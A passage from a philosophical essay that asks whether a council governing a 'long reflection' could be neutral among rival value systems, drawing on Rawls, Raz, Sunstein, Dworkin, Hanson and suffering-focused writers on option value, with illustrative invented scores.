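MacAskill might deny the first premise. If so little is lost by waiting, and waiting greatly improves what people do with the universe, then even expansionists benefit, and perhaps everybody does. But the premise requires only that one value system gain and another lose. Preservationists gain from waiting as long as there is some chance that people will decide to leave the stars alone. Those who are sure they already know what to do, and have the power to do it now, can only lose. People with the present-people view can also lose, if the rule withholds the medicine that would keep them alive. Even if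 everyone did gain, some would gain more than others.

The second premise is too simple. A council could allow launches to the nearest hundred stars and forbid the rest, or allow only probes that people can recall. These compromises narrow the disagreement but do not end it, because the council still has to choose how many stars to open and when. Opening more stars will usually help expansionists and hurt preservationists. The council also cannot avoid the choice by declining to make a rule, because somebody will launch if nobody stops them.

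The step to the third line is valid, but it shows only that waiting and acting each have unequal effects compared with the other. It does not follow that waiting has unequal effects compared with the right baseline. If waiting is the right baseline, a council that tells everyone to wait has not changed anybody's prospects, and people who complain about the delay are asking for a favour. To reach the conclusion, a critic must add that neither waiting nor acting has a better claim to be the baseline.

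### Helping, hindering and the choice of a baseline

Philosophers have discussed this problem in ordinary conflicts. Alan Montefiore proposed in 1975 that being neutral between two parties means doing one's best to help or hinder them equally. He then imagined a father whose two quarrelling children each ask for his support. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. The father has helped neither child, so he seems to be neutral by this definition, but the younger one may well find this a strange sort of neutrality. Similarly, if a council stays out of the dispute over space, the people who already own launch sites will get their way.

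Joseph Raz discusses a similar difficulty in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his example, the Reds are at war with the Blues. Our country has long sold food to the Reds, which helps them keep fighting, and has never traded with the Blues. Continuing the sales helps the Reds, but ending the sales seems to hinder them. We can call it neutral to continue if the baseline is what we have normally done, or to stop if the baseline is having no dealings with either side.

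Raz does not conclude that neutrality is always impossible. He holds that failing to help someone is often different from hindering them, and he distinguishes comprehensive neutrality from narrow neutrality. Comprehensive neutrality requires helping or hindering the parties equally in everything relevant to the conflict. Narrow neutrality requires this only for things they would not want if there were no conflict. Under the narrow standard, we may keep selling the Reds food, which they need in peacetime too, but may not sell them weapons unless we do the same for the Blues. A council could meet this standard by refusing to give any side the means to crush its opponents. The standard would not tell the council what to do about probes, because expansionists would want to launch them even if nobody objected. Under the comprehensive standard, probes count, and the council again needs a baseline.

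The most tempting baseline is the world as it is, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised American judges for choosing it without noticing, most famously in his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Employers and bakers owed their wealth and legal rights partly to property and contract law, which governments had made and enforced. According to Sunstein, the judges treated this distribution as a natural fact, so leaving it alone looked neutral to them and changing it looked partisan. He calls this mistake status quo neutrality.

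The same court took a different approach in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down their ornamental red cedars because the trees carried a fungus that was ruining nearby apple orchards. The court reasoned that the state would also have made a choice by doing nothing and letting the apple trees suffer. A council deciding about probes faces the same kind of choice. Preservationists have no right to keep the stars untouched just because they are untouched today, which is mainly because nobody can reach them. The owners of the launch sites got them through property law, public contracts and subsidies, and that gives them no obvious right to the galaxy.

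To see how much depends on the baseline, suppose we could score how well four value systems fare under three policies, from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented. We assume that people who launch at once will use space 50 per cent as well as they could, that reflection would raise this to 90 per cent but has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a decision to leave space alone, and that waiting delays treatments for ageing.

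| Value system | Launch at once | Wait 10,000 years | Never launch | Effect of waiting, compared with launching at once | Effect of waiting, compared with never launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist | 50 | 63 | 0 | +13 | +63 |
| Preservationist | 0 | 30 | 100 | +30 | −70 |
| Present-people | 60 | 20 | 20 | −40 | 0 |
| Easily satisfied | 80 | 90 | 90 | +10 | 0 |

The rule is the same in the last two columns, and only the baseline differs. Compared with an immediate launch, the wait helps preservationists the most and badly hurts people who hold the present-people view. Compared with a world in which nobody ever launches, it is a great gain for expansionists and a disaster for preservationists.

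The table also shows that a rule can in principle affect all value systems equally, but this means very little until somebody defends a baseline. If the baseline is the wait itself, the wait has zero effect on every value system, so it meets the definition perfectly. But so does any other policy when we compare it with itself, including a policy of handing the galaxy to one family. If the baseline is instead what would have happened without a council, the council has to guess who would have won a race for the stars, and its rules will then protect the likely winners. If the baseline is an equal share of the universe for everyone, the council has assumed that the universe belongs to people in equal parts, which preservationists deny. Each choice depends on a view about who is entitled to what, and people disagree about that as much as they do about the good life.

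### Whether compensation restores equality

Under the general argument, a council might still compensate the losers. Suppose the council has chosen the immediate launch as its baseline. In the table, people with the present-people view lose 40 points by waiting, and the council could make up the loss by releasing treatments for ageing early. If their score rose to 70, everyone would be better off than under an immediate launch, which would satisfy MacAskill's test.

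Equal effect requires more. People with the easily satisfied view start at 80, so they can gain at most 20 points, and equal effect would hold everyone else to the same gain. Preservationists would then need a score of 20, which means a 20 per cent chance that space stays empty. With an 80 per cent chance of settlement and worlds that are 90 per cent as good as possible, expansionists would score 72, but a 20-point gain would take them only to 70. The council would therefore have to deliberately make the settled worlds slightly worse than they could be, which would benefit nobody. This is the familiar objection that equality can require levelling down, and it is a reason to think equal effect undesirable even where the council can achieve it.

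A more serious problem is that the calculation requires the council to reduce the chance that people will decide to leave space alone from 30 per cent to 20, when that decision is supposed to depend on what people learn during the reflection. If the council fixes the odds beforehand, the arguments no longer determine the result. Any inquiry worth having will eventually help the views it supports and harm those it refutes. The most a council could promise is that nobody knows at the start whom the inquiry will help, and some people will not believe even this. A suffering-focused person, for example, may think it obvious that a powerful, optimistic civilisation will decide to expand.

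Compensation also requires something that the losers will accept and are able to receive. An expansionist who loses a few thousand galaxies can take others instead. A preservationist who thinks that a single probe would spoil the wilderness for ever cannot accept a larger reserve in exchange, any more than a believer can accept money for permission to destroy a holy place. The council would have to compensate people who die in the second century of a 10,000-year wait while they are still alive. Compensation therefore works best for people whose values resemble ordinary economic interests, and a council that relied on it would favour them.

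### What it takes to make everyone wait

The losses discussed so far come from the delay itself, but critics of the long reflection argue that enforcing the delay would do more damage. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, points out that irreversible change is common and rarely comes from a single dramatic decision. It usually builds up from many people's small choices, which influence one another, and within a few decades the results are so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously difficult. The spread of cars and the decline of arranged marriage are plausible examples. Governments can try to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic by controlling a few dangerous activities, but to prevent all practically irreversible change for centuries, they would have to control almost everything. Hanson thinks such a system would amount to a world government.

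Hanson also expects the system to change people's values. People would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the interim might last for ever. Hanson objects to a general halt, but he allows that people might slow change in a few areas for limited periods before especially important decisions.

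If Hanson is right, the interim rules favour people who like stability and trust central authority, regardless of their views about galaxies. The rules would burden people who value experiment, independence or family customs that the authorities consider risky, and calculations about the expansion of the universe do not include that burden.

Stocker argues that the difficulty begins before the reflection does. His example is nuclear war, whose danger comes mainly from politics. Ending that danger for good might require a global government or a single dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create either is one of the great choices the reflection was meant to examine. Stocker says the same about enhancing human intelligence, which MacAskill has suggested might help people find the right moral view, and about extending human lives, which might be the only way to give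 people a stake in the outcome.

Stocker argues that once the reflection has begun, whoever leaves first may gain so much that breaking the agreement is worthwhile. Everyone knows this, so everyone expects somebody to break it, which makes going first even more attractive. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could sustain the period of reflection. That conclusion is too strong. His reasoning applies when the first launch is likely to succeed and bring a decisive advantage, and a modest inspection system might make success unlikely enough to deter people. But inspectors would have to watch every possible launch site for the whole period, and Stocker is right that somebody would first have to give them that power.

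His objection makes a baseline harder to find. By the first day of the reflection, people may already have created a world government and altered human minds. If a council measured the effects of its rules from that day, its baseline would include the results of a long series of disputed decisions. Treating that baseline as neutral would repeat the mistake that Sunstein found in *Lochner*.

Defenders can reply that the reflection requires a ban only on the few acts that nobody could undo even in principle, such as launching self-replicating probes, and leaves people free to change their customs, cities and technologies. This answers much of Hanson's objection, since controlling launches is more like controlling nuclear weapons than like controlling everyday life. But the line between acts that are impossible to undo and acts that are very hard to undo is unclear. With enough effort and coordination,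 people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. And many of the changes the reflection was meant to guard against, such as a gradual loss of interest in freedom, happen through small steps that the narrower rule permits.

Defenders of interim stewardship can also point out that if nobody pauses, competition and accident will produce a permanent outcome that no one has examined. Stocker's argument proves only that some disputed decisions must come first. A world government that later generations can dissolve leaves more options open than a galaxy full of probes. The encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum raises the further worry that reducing risk so often conflicts with keeping moral options open that it may be a mistake to speak of two separate stages. Defenders could accept this and practise caution about permanent choices from now on, which would bring them closer to MacAskill's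 viatopia.

The reflection might also be short, which Stocker considers the best answer to his own argument. If a large enough computer could do the necessary thinking in days, no generation would have to be sacrificed and nobody would have much time to defect. He replies that people would still have to build the machine, and might commit themselves to a terrible future while doing so. A shorter wait would still remove most of the inequality between expansionists and people with the present-people view, without compensating anyone.

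### Whether unequal effects matter

A critic who shows that interim rules affect value systems unequally must also show that this is objectionable. Rawls did not think that citizens could complain merely because a just society made their way of life less popular. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, likewise finds neutrality of justification more plausible than neutrality of effect. Nozick's example of the law against rape illustrates that some unequal effects give nobody a grievance.

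The main dissent is Steven Wall's 2001 article, *Neutrality and Responsibility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. One common reason for dismissing neutrality of effect is that people are responsible for their own values. If I choose an expensive way of life, I cannot demand that others pay for it, and if my religion loses members in a free society, I have had my chance to persuade them. This reason is weaker than it looks even for an ordinary state, because people do not choose most of their convictions, and whether a way of life is expensive depends partly on the laws. It is weaker still for the long reflection, because wanting to go on living is not a chosen expensive taste, and someone who dies because a council withheld a treatment has not simply failed to persuade others.

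Two features of the interim seem to make effects matter more than they do in a state. The first is that some losses are permanent. A party that loses an election can win the next one, and a religion that has lost its followers may recover them later, but nobody can bring back those who died waiting or recall a wave of probes. To matter in this way, a loss must also be large by the standards of the people who suffer it. The galaxies that move out of reach during the reflection are gone for good, but they are so small a share that even expansionists have little reason to mind.

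The second is that nobody can leave. A citizen who dislikes a country's laws can sometimes move to another country, and that possibility restrains governments that want to keep their citizens. A world council would not face that restraint, because there would be nowhere else on Earth to go and the council forbids leaving Earth to found a new society. David Hume would have doubted how much this difference matters. He compared a poor man's supposed freedom to leave his country to that of a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who is free to jump into the sea. If most people cannot really leave ordinary states either, the council is not unique in this respect, though some people do emigrate.

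It is also harder for the council than for Rawls's state to tell the losers that it has treated them justly, because justice is itself in dispute during the reflection. The council therefore has less reason to dismiss a complaint about effects as irrelevant. Rawls's claim that nobody can measure such effects also has less force here. It holds for the influence of a long wait on what people come to believe, but not for the number of galaxies that move out of reach or the deaths of people who do not receive a treatment.

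None of this requires a council to make effects equal. Doing so would mean giving more to those who claimed to have more at stake, and a fanatic who regarded a single day's delay as an infinite loss could make demands that nobody else could meet. The case for taking effects seriously supports a more limited duty: before the council imposes a large and permanent loss on the followers of one value system, it should give them a reason that does not amount to saying their values are wrong. Lowry reports an argument by the philosopher Michael Pendlebury that the distinction between neutrality of effect and neutrality of justification is less clear than people suppose. The long reflection is one example, because a council that knows who will lose by the delay has to justify accepting that loss as well as the delay itself. It may be able to tell expansionists that, by their own standards, they lose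 almost nothing by waiting, but it cannot say this to people who want to live to see the result.

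## Holding resources and options that every side could use

Stewards might escape many of these complaints if they held only what every side will want. A guardian who looks after a child's inheritance does not know whether the child will become a monk or a racing driver, but she can keep the money safe, pay for a good school and take the child to the dentist, and nobody would accuse her of favouring either life. A council could look after humanity's resources in the same way. It would hold them because everyone has a use for them, so it would not have to make its effects on each side equal.

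### From primary goods to societal primary goods

The best-known list of such things comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks which principles of justice people would agree on if they had to choose behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing how societies work in general but not their own class, talents or conception of the good. The veil stops them from rigging the rules in their own favour, but people who do not know what they want also cannot tell which rules would help them get it. Rawls answers that they would still want primary goods, and would want more of them rather than less. Some of these, such as health and intelligence, come largely from nature. Social institutions distribute others, including money, power, opportunities, and basic rights and freedoms. Rawls also includes the social bases of self-respect, meaning the conditions that let people feel their lives and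 plans are worthwhile.

In *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973), Scanlon points out that Rawls must claim both that primary goods are worth wanting on any conception of the good and that everyone could accept at least a rough ranking of different bundles of them. The ranking would have to show, for example, whether a large income with few liberties counts as a larger or smaller bundle than a small income with many.

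In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill extends the idea from persons to societies. A societal primary good is something that would benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for. His provisional list has five items: abundance, advanced science and technology, enough coordination to prevent wars and similarly ruinous contests, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He lists preserving options separately, among the conditions that help a society to steer, along with others such as people's motivation to reflect on their values and enough stability to protect the whole arrangement (which could itself become a form of lock-in).

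Rawls noted that some people might turn out not to want more wealth, for religious or other reasons, and answered that nobody would force them to take it. This answer works less well for goods held by a society. A hermit can leave his money in the bank, but he cannot decline his society's missiles, and if his neighbours can launch probes, his own refusal to launch any does not keep the stars untouched. MacAskill's list also doesn't specify who controls the goods on it, so a society counts as having technological capability whether everybody shares it or one family keeps it.

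### The complaint that these goods suit some people better

Two critics challenged Rawls's list of primary goods in 1973. Thomas Nagel argued in "Rawls on Justice" that these goods are not equally useful to everyone. They help people who pursue their own plans with their own means much more than people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, because nobody can buy such a society with an individual income. Adina Schwartz, in "Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods", imagined a person who emerges from behind the veil of ignorance and finds that she is a socialist. She has chosen principles on the assumption that more wealth is always better, and must now live among people who organise their lives around getting it.

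A socialist can give away her own money, but she cannot change what her neighbours want. In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), Rawls replied that wealth need not serve individual consumers, since churches, universities and other associations can hold it too. This helps a socialist who wants to found a commune, but not one who objects to the society around it.

Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, develops the complaint by comparing two societies that both respect basic rights. The first has private property, markets and voluntary associations. In the second, people have overlapping claims on the same land and goods, owe open-ended duties to relatives and neighbours, and belong to groups they were born into. Rawls thinks people get their self-respect from equal rights and from voluntary associations whose members value each other's efforts, which fits the first society well. A defender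 of the second may reply that the right kind of self-respect comes from belonging and tradition. Both sides accept self-respect as a primary good but disagree about what provides it. MacAskill's list may attract agreement in the same way. Everyone favours coordination when the word is left vague, even if one reader imagines a treaty between independent states and another imagines a world church.

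In 1975 the philosopher Allen Buchanan defended primary goods with an argument much like the case for the long reflection. Anyone may be mistaken about what is good, so a rational person stays open to changing her mind and wants things that will still be useful if she does. Free speech helps her discover her mistakes, and wealth lets her act on whatever she comes to believe. By this argument, even a convinced expansionist should want flexible resources, because she might become a preservationist.

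Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who believes that, with so much misery in the world, he should work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic admits that he might become a hedonist in old age. Kis thinks that if he saves for that possibility, he has already abandoned his convictions. That goes a little too far, since people can believe something firmly and still insure against being wrong. But the ascetic cannot keep his resources flexible for free, because any money he saves for his future self is money that a hungry person does not get today.

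Kis also mentions Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows that he will be more conservative by then, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he cannot revoke without his wife's consent. Buchanan assumes that people who change their minds will usually have learned something, but the nobleman expects his own change of mind to be for the worse. Someone who distrusts the council's successors 5,000 years from now could reasonably want a similar document, and would not want those successors to have flexible resources.

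Rawls later narrowed his claim, presenting primary goods as what citizens of a constitutional democracy need instead of what any rational person would want. Kis says this version assumes that citizens of such a democracy come to share certain ideas of freedom and equality, and that those whose religion or philosophy conflicts with these ideas gradually revise it, until few conflicting doctrines remain. Kis doubts that political convictions always prevail over religious or philosophical ones. He adds that, even if they do, Rawls can no longer use his theory to judge other kinds of society. The problem is worse for the long reflection, because MacAskill wants goods that are useful to people whatever future they are aiming for, and some of these people reject constitutional democracy. A council that relied on Rawls's later reply would have to count on their views disappearing over time.

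Stewards might try to hold something with no built-in purpose, like the "manna" imagined by the legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman, which people can divide endlessly and turn into anything they like. Kis objects that in reality people own particular bundles of things, and somebody must still decide which bundles are equal. A council with very advanced technology might come closer to having manna, since it could turn the energy of stars to almost any use. But preservationists want the stars left as they are, so a council that treats a galaxy as general-purpose energy has already decided against them.

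### MacAskill's list and the six value systems

The table gives a rough verdict on each of MacAskill's five goods for each of the six value systems.

| Value system | Abundance | Knowledge and technology | Coordination | Gains from trade | Low catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist | Useful | Essential | Useful | Useful | Essential |
| Suffering-focused | Mixed | Disputed | Useful | Useful, with dangers | Depends on the catastrophe |
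| Present-people | Useful | Useful, especially medicine | Useful | Useful | Useful within their lifetimes |
| Preservationist | Harmful if it uses up wild places | Mostly a threat | Useful | Of little use | Useful, except on the extreme version |
| Settled-doctrine | Depends on the doctrine | Depends on the doctrine | Useful unless they expect to win a war | Depends on the doctrine | Usually useful |
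| Easily satisfied | Useful up to a point | Useful up to a point | Useful | Useful | Essential |

Coordination comes closest to being useful to every side. Expansionists do not want a war to ruin their chances, preservationists need cooperation to enforce any limit on launches, and suffering-focused people have a special reason to fear conflict, because an enemy might cause suffering on purpose or threaten to. The exceptions are people strong enough to get their way by force. Rawls said that dividing goods according to who can make the best threats is not a principle of justice, and most people would agree. The council can therefore dismiss their complaint, but only by relying on a view about justice.

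Kis describes how trade can destroy a way of life that nobody meant to give up, even though both sides agree to every exchange. In his example, people who have a surplus in a good year support those who run short. Then some of them start selling part of their surplus, each expecting the others to go on giving. When enough people do this, those who run short have to borrow and have nothing left to give in later years, and the system of gifts collapses. Kis uses the example against Kymlicka's view that there are no grounds for complaint when a way of life loses followers through their free choices. The people in his example chose freely, but they never had the chance to choose between a society of gifts and a society of markets. A religious community that shares its goods as a duty could raise the same objection to a council that opened the whole world to trade.

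Abundance is most useful to people whose plans need a lot of resources. Someone who hopes for one lasting civilisation needs enough to sustain it, and wealth beyond that may be a disadvantage because it goes to neighbours with larger ambitions. Some religious people also regard riches as a temptation. The council could give them less, as Rawls suggests, but their children would still grow up in a rich world.

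Nearly everyone says they want a low risk of catastrophe, but they don't all mean the same catastrophes. In Ord's sense, an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's potential. Many suffering-focused writers worry more about "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives an example of how much the two can differ. In a future with 10^35 happy individuals, some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. Only about one individual in ten billion is unhappy, so humanity has not lost its potential, yet the victims number more than a thousand trillion times the present human population. A council that measured its success by existential risk would overlook this event. One that gave s-risks priority might restrict expansion in ways that expansionists would consider catastrophic.

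### Is technological power good for people who fear suffering?

Technology is the hardest item for MacAskill to defend. It has relieved much suffering through anaesthetics, vaccines and better harvests, and it might let people farm without animals or make wild animals' lives less painful. But DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, counts technology among the forces that could produce enormous numbers of beings whose lives consist mainly of severe suffering. He distinguishes three kinds of suffering: side effects of large projects, suffering that powerful beings inflict deliberately, and natural suffering that occurs without anyone's involvement. Greater technological power makes the side effects larger and cruelty more effective, but it helps with natural suffering only if somebody chooses to use it for that.

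Suppose Earth contains one unit of suffering. With advanced technology, there is a 95 per cent chance that compassionate people will take charge and eliminate it, and a 5 per cent chance that careless people will fill a thousand worlds, each with as much suffering as Earth has now. The expected amount is 50 units (5 per cent of 1,000), so a suffering-focused person would prefer a future without the technology, even though it will probably do good. Now suppose instead that a thousand other worlds already have suffering inhabitants whom nobody can help without advanced technology. Without it, about 1,000 units of suffering remain. With it, the compassionate people eliminate all of the suffering and the careless ones double it, for an expected total of about 100 units, so the same person should now strongly want the technology.

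The numbers are invented, but they show that the answer depends on who will control the technology and on whether there is anyone out there to help. A council cannot know the first when the reflection begins, and it may not know the second. MacAskill could say that technology is a good only in combination with the other items, since a society with wisdom, low risk and good coordination would use it well. This is plausible, and suffering-focused people might agree. But then a council cannot safely accumulate technology in advance, because technology becomes a primary good only if the rest of the project succeeds.

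Preservationists have a simpler objection. Distance now protects the stars better than any law could, but once people can build self-replicating probes, the stars will be safe only as long as everyone chooses not to launch one. A council might allow research on medicine and forbid research on propulsion. That would suit preservationists and people who hold the present-people view, but expansionists would object.

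Even people who want all five goods may disagree about how much of each to have, which is Scanlon's second problem again. For example, MacAskill describes a hard choice between speeding AI up for cures and wealth and slowing it down for security, both of which are on his list. Rawls dealt with a similar difficulty by ranking his principles strictly, so that no amount of wealth can make up for a loss of basic liberty. A council could put safety first in the same way. Expansionists would approve, since on Bostrom's figures they should accept delays of millions of years for a small gain in safety, but people who hope to live long enough for a cure for ageing would object.

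### What it is worth to keep a choice open

If stewards cannot find resources that everyone wants, they might preserve options instead. They would not develop anything that one side fears, and would only make sure that nobody takes the decision too early. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open because one may later learn which choice is best. Suppose that settling the galaxy is equally likely to be worth 100 or minus 100, and that leaving it alone is worth 0. Anyone who has to decide now can expect 0 either way. If people can wait, find out the answer and act on it, they get 100 half of the time and 0 the other half, so they can expect 50. If v is the unknown value of settlement and E stands for the expected value, the option is worth

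E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0)

before subtracting the cost of the delay. In this example that is 50 minus 0.

The option has value, here 50, only because people do not yet know the answer, expect to find it out, and will act on what they find. The formula also requires a number for v, which depends on the value system.

### Dworkin on conservation and culture

A related argument in political philosophy does not depend on anyone's uncertainty. In "Liberalism" (1978), Ronald Dworkin held that a government treats its citizens as equals only if it stays as neutral as it can on what makes a life good. He argued that a liberal government may still spend public money to save a forest, even if most people would rather have what they could build there. It cannot justify this by saying that walking in the woods is a finer way to live than shopping. But it can argue that development, once started, tends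 to feed on itself and cannot be undone. Development may make a way of life that people found satisfying in the past unavailable to later generations, who will not know what they are missing. A process that eliminates some ways of life is not neutral between them, so a government that stops it is not taking sides.

The argument seems to apply especially well to self-replicating probes, which consume what they find and which nobody can call back. But it supports much less than leaving the cosmos unused. Dworkin is concerned with ways of life that people have led and valued, and nobody has lived in another galaxy. People on Earth can enjoy the night sky, but distant settlement would hardly affect that. The Andromeda galaxy is about two and a half million light years away, so if people began to transform it, nobody on Earth could see any change for at least another two and a half million years.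 The preservationist objects to the loss of the wild galaxy itself, whether or not anyone notices. Protecting something for its own sake means acting on a view about what has value, which Dworkin's argument was supposed to avoid.

Dworkin's argument also counts against a permanent ban on leaving the solar system. Such a ban would make life among the stars unavailable and eventually perhaps unimaginable, so expansionists could say that it is not neutral. His reasoning supports a temporary halt, and perhaps permanent reserves large enough for people to go on knowing what an untouched region is like, but it does not support leaving everything alone forever.

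His second argument, in "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), distinguishes particular cultural works, such as paintings and operas, from the structure that makes them possible, which includes a shared language, artistic traditions and the forms that artists adapt or rebel against. Market demand alone cannot settle how much of this structure to keep, because the structure shapes what later generations will be able to want. Dworkin described people as trustees for those who come later, and thought we have a duty to leave the structure at least as rich as we found it. By "rich" he meant offering many distinct and complex possibilities. He recommended that governments generally support art through broad measures, such as tax relief for donations, and aim at diversity and innovation in the culture as a whole rather than excellence in particular works.

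Trusteeship is close to what the council has in mind, and a duty to pass on languages, religions and arts through 10,000 years of waiting would be a sensible interim rule. But the argument fails as a reason to leave the cosmos unused, because an empty galaxy has no culture. If richness means many distinct possibilities, a thousand settled worlds that developed separately would probably be richer than one, although a galaxy full of identical colonies would add little. A trustee of cultural richness may therefore lean towards careful expansion.

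The neutrality of the duty is also doubtful. Dworkin replied to the charge of paternalism that a rich culture gives people more choice, so it does not push them towards any particular life. But some people who hold a settled doctrine do not want their children to have more choice. They think a simple and pious culture is better than a complex one full of doubt, and that a child who never hears of the alternatives has lost nothing. A council can still decide to preserve a rich culture, but it cannot claim that the decision is neutral towards their view.

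### Counting options

MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible. To apply this, a council has to compare how much variety its choices would preserve, and counting possible futures does not work. Suppose people could paint each of a thousand barren moons any of ten colours, which gives 10^1000 possible futures. Destroying one moon would eliminate nine-tenths of these futures, but hardly anyone would think this a greater loss of options than the disappearance of Buddhism.

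Charles Taylor made a similar point about freedom in "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979). Communist Albania had abolished religion, but it probably had far fewer traffic lights per person than Britain. Drivers stop at lights many times a day, whereas most people worship once a week or never, so if we measured freedom by counting the acts a state prevents, Albania might rank as freer than Britain. Taylor thought this absurd, because freedom to worship matters much more than freedom to drive through a crossing. We can compare freedoms only if we have some idea of what is important in people's lives.

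The council also needs an idea of which options matter, and this differs between value systems. An expansionist who looks at the probe ban sees billions of possible civilisations at risk. A preservationist sees one option, wilderness, and thinks the council should guard it more closely than the many kinds of settlement, because a single launch would end it, while people could still choose to settle later. Every option rules out others. If the council keeps it possible for people to alter their own minds and bodies, it may lose the possibility of a humanity that has never done so. Preserving every option would also mean preserving the option of building worlds full of captives.

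One remedy is to weight each option by the chance that people will choose it after reflection. The council would ignore the colour of moons, since nobody is likely to care about it later. But to decide what to protect, the council would have to forecast the result of the reflection before the reflection began. A view that looked unpopular at the start would get less protection, which would make it less likely to succeed.

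A more modest rule gives priority to options that nobody could restore once they were lost. A language with no speakers or records is gone, while people can easily revive a banned sport. The council would still have to decide which options are important, but it could set many disputes aside because most of what people quarrel about is recoverable. The remaining disputes are those in which both choices are hard to reverse. On the council's own argument, the probe ban is not one of them, as long as it really is temporary.

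### Where the option to stop is missing

Suffering-focused writers have made the most detailed objections to the option value argument for preventing extinction. According to this argument, if we are unsure whether humanity's future will be good, we should keep civilisation going, because our descendants will understand the question better than we do. If they conclude that the future will be bad, they can decline to settle space or even end humanity, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

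Winston Oswald-Drummond (2023), in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, objects that this option is missing from exactly the futures where it is needed. In a world with suffering on a huge scale, people are unlikely to be able or willing to stop and reflect together. If they were, the world would probably not be so bad. He quotes an earlier version of the argument from Lukas Gloor's 2018 essay. Gloor says that relying on option value provides for suffering-focused morality only where careful and modest altruists are in charge, which is where such provision is least needed.

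An option to stop may prevent little suffering if only careful people can and will use it. Suppose that careful people govern eighty of a hundred equally likely futures, and careless or cruel people govern the other twenty. Each of the eighty contains one unit of suffering and each of the twenty contains 100, for a total of 2,080 units. Stopping in all eighty of the careful people's futures would prevent at most 80 units, less than 4 per cent of the total.

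A reader of Oswald-Drummond's post added that keeping a choice open can have option disvalue, because it also keeps open the possibility of losing control and ending up with the worst outcome. In the earlier calculation, suppose that settlement is still worth 100 if it is good, but that a suffering-focused person values the bad result at minus 1,000. If people who learn that settlement is bad refrain from it with probability q, keeping the choice open is worth 50 − 500(1 − q), which is positive only if q is more than 90 per cent. At 80 per cent it is minus 50, so this person would do better to rule out settlement permanently now.

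Gloor does not dismiss option value. He mentions three points in its favour:

- Some danger of great suffering will remain even after a long reflection, and people who have reflected could reduce it.
- Our descendants will know more, and may discover something that changes the question. They might find that there is more to fear from failing to prevent suffering than from causing it.
- If many people come to favour expansion after careful thought, this may be a sign that the future is better, by the standards of people who favour expansion, than it looks to us now.

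He concludes that option value makes it more important to prevent extinction, though not overwhelmingly so. Some people argue that anyone who gives even a 1 to 20 per cent chance to the views that favour a large future should put survival first. Gloor thinks this is far too quick, although the argument becomes highly relevant to people with larger doubts. He adds that people on both sides have reason to work on making the future better if humanity survives. Oswald-Drummond likewise does not want anybody to increase the risk of extinction, and wants some resources to go towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance.

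These objections are stronger against the first of Ord's stages than against the second. The long reflection itself begins when humanity is safe, and if careful people are in charge by then, suffering-focused people have much less to fear. They also have a reason of their own to support the probe ban. Oswald-Drummond observes elsewhere in the post that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations may make it very hard to agree on preventing suffering, or on anything else. So a suffering-focused person can accept the ban and still object to a council that treats survival as a good for everyone, and spends most of its resources on it, before anyone knows who will govern the survivors.

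### Who gains when the future stays open

Option value mainly benefits people who are unsure of their moral views. A philosopher torn between several views gains a great deal from 10,000 years of inquiry in which nothing is decided. Someone with a settled doctrine gains none of this, and may think it inherently wrong to keep a godless future possible. People with the easily satisfied view can have doubts and still gain little from openness, because they want one planet to remain safe and would lose it in many of the futures left open. They would gain more from a permanent guarantee of its safety, which is a small form of lock-in. Preservationists could make the same argument for a permanent treaty to protect the stars.

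The guardian with the inheritance did not face this difficulty, because the child who goes without the money now will spend it later. The guardian can justify her caution to the child by pointing to the child's own future. The council, however, asks people alive today to leave resources unused so that other people, 400 generations later, can decide what to do with them. That purpose gives a starving person today no reason based on her own future. The council can tell her that later generations matter too, and this may well be true, but people who hold the present-people view deny that it is a reason to bring those generations into existence or to save anything for them.

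## Whether a method of reflection can be impartial

Postponing a decision is worthwhile only if people learn something while they wait, so the interim needs a method of inquiry as well as a store of resources. In his viatopia essay for Forethought, MacAskill wants society to organise its deliberation so that "better arguments and ideas win out over time". A council that adopted this as an interim rule would need a way to tell which arguments are better, and people disagree about that even though they all want the better arguments to win.

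No experiment can settle a disagreement between an expansionist and a suffering-focused person about whether a billion happy lives can make up for one life of torture. The council could judge arguments by how many people they persuade, but flattery and repetition persuade people too. It could appoint expert judges, but whoever picks them would have a great deal of influence over the result. Or it could publish standards for a good argument, such as consistency, simplicity and agreement with people's firmest moral intuitions.

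Published standards seem fairest, but somebody has to weight them. Suppose the judges give the total view 9 out of 10 for simplicity and 4 for its fit with intuition, since it implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, flourishing one. A more complicated view, which cares about present people, art and wilderness, gets 5 for simplicity and 7 for fit. If simplicity has weight w and fit has weight 1 − w, the total view wins when

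9w + 4(1 − w) > 5w + 7(1 − w)

which means when w is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The judges could agree on every score, and the choice of w would still decide the contest. Someone with the settled-doctrine view has a more basic complaint, because the scorecard has no column for scripture.

### Retreating to shared premises

Larmore's proposal does not rely on judges. In *Patterns of Moral Complexity*, he describes what two people should do when they disagree but want to keep talking. Each sets aside the beliefs that the other rejects, and they look for premises they both still accept. From there they can try to argue their way back to the disputed point, or turn to another part of the problem where agreement is more likely. Both can keep their disputed beliefs, but they do not use them as premises in this conversation.

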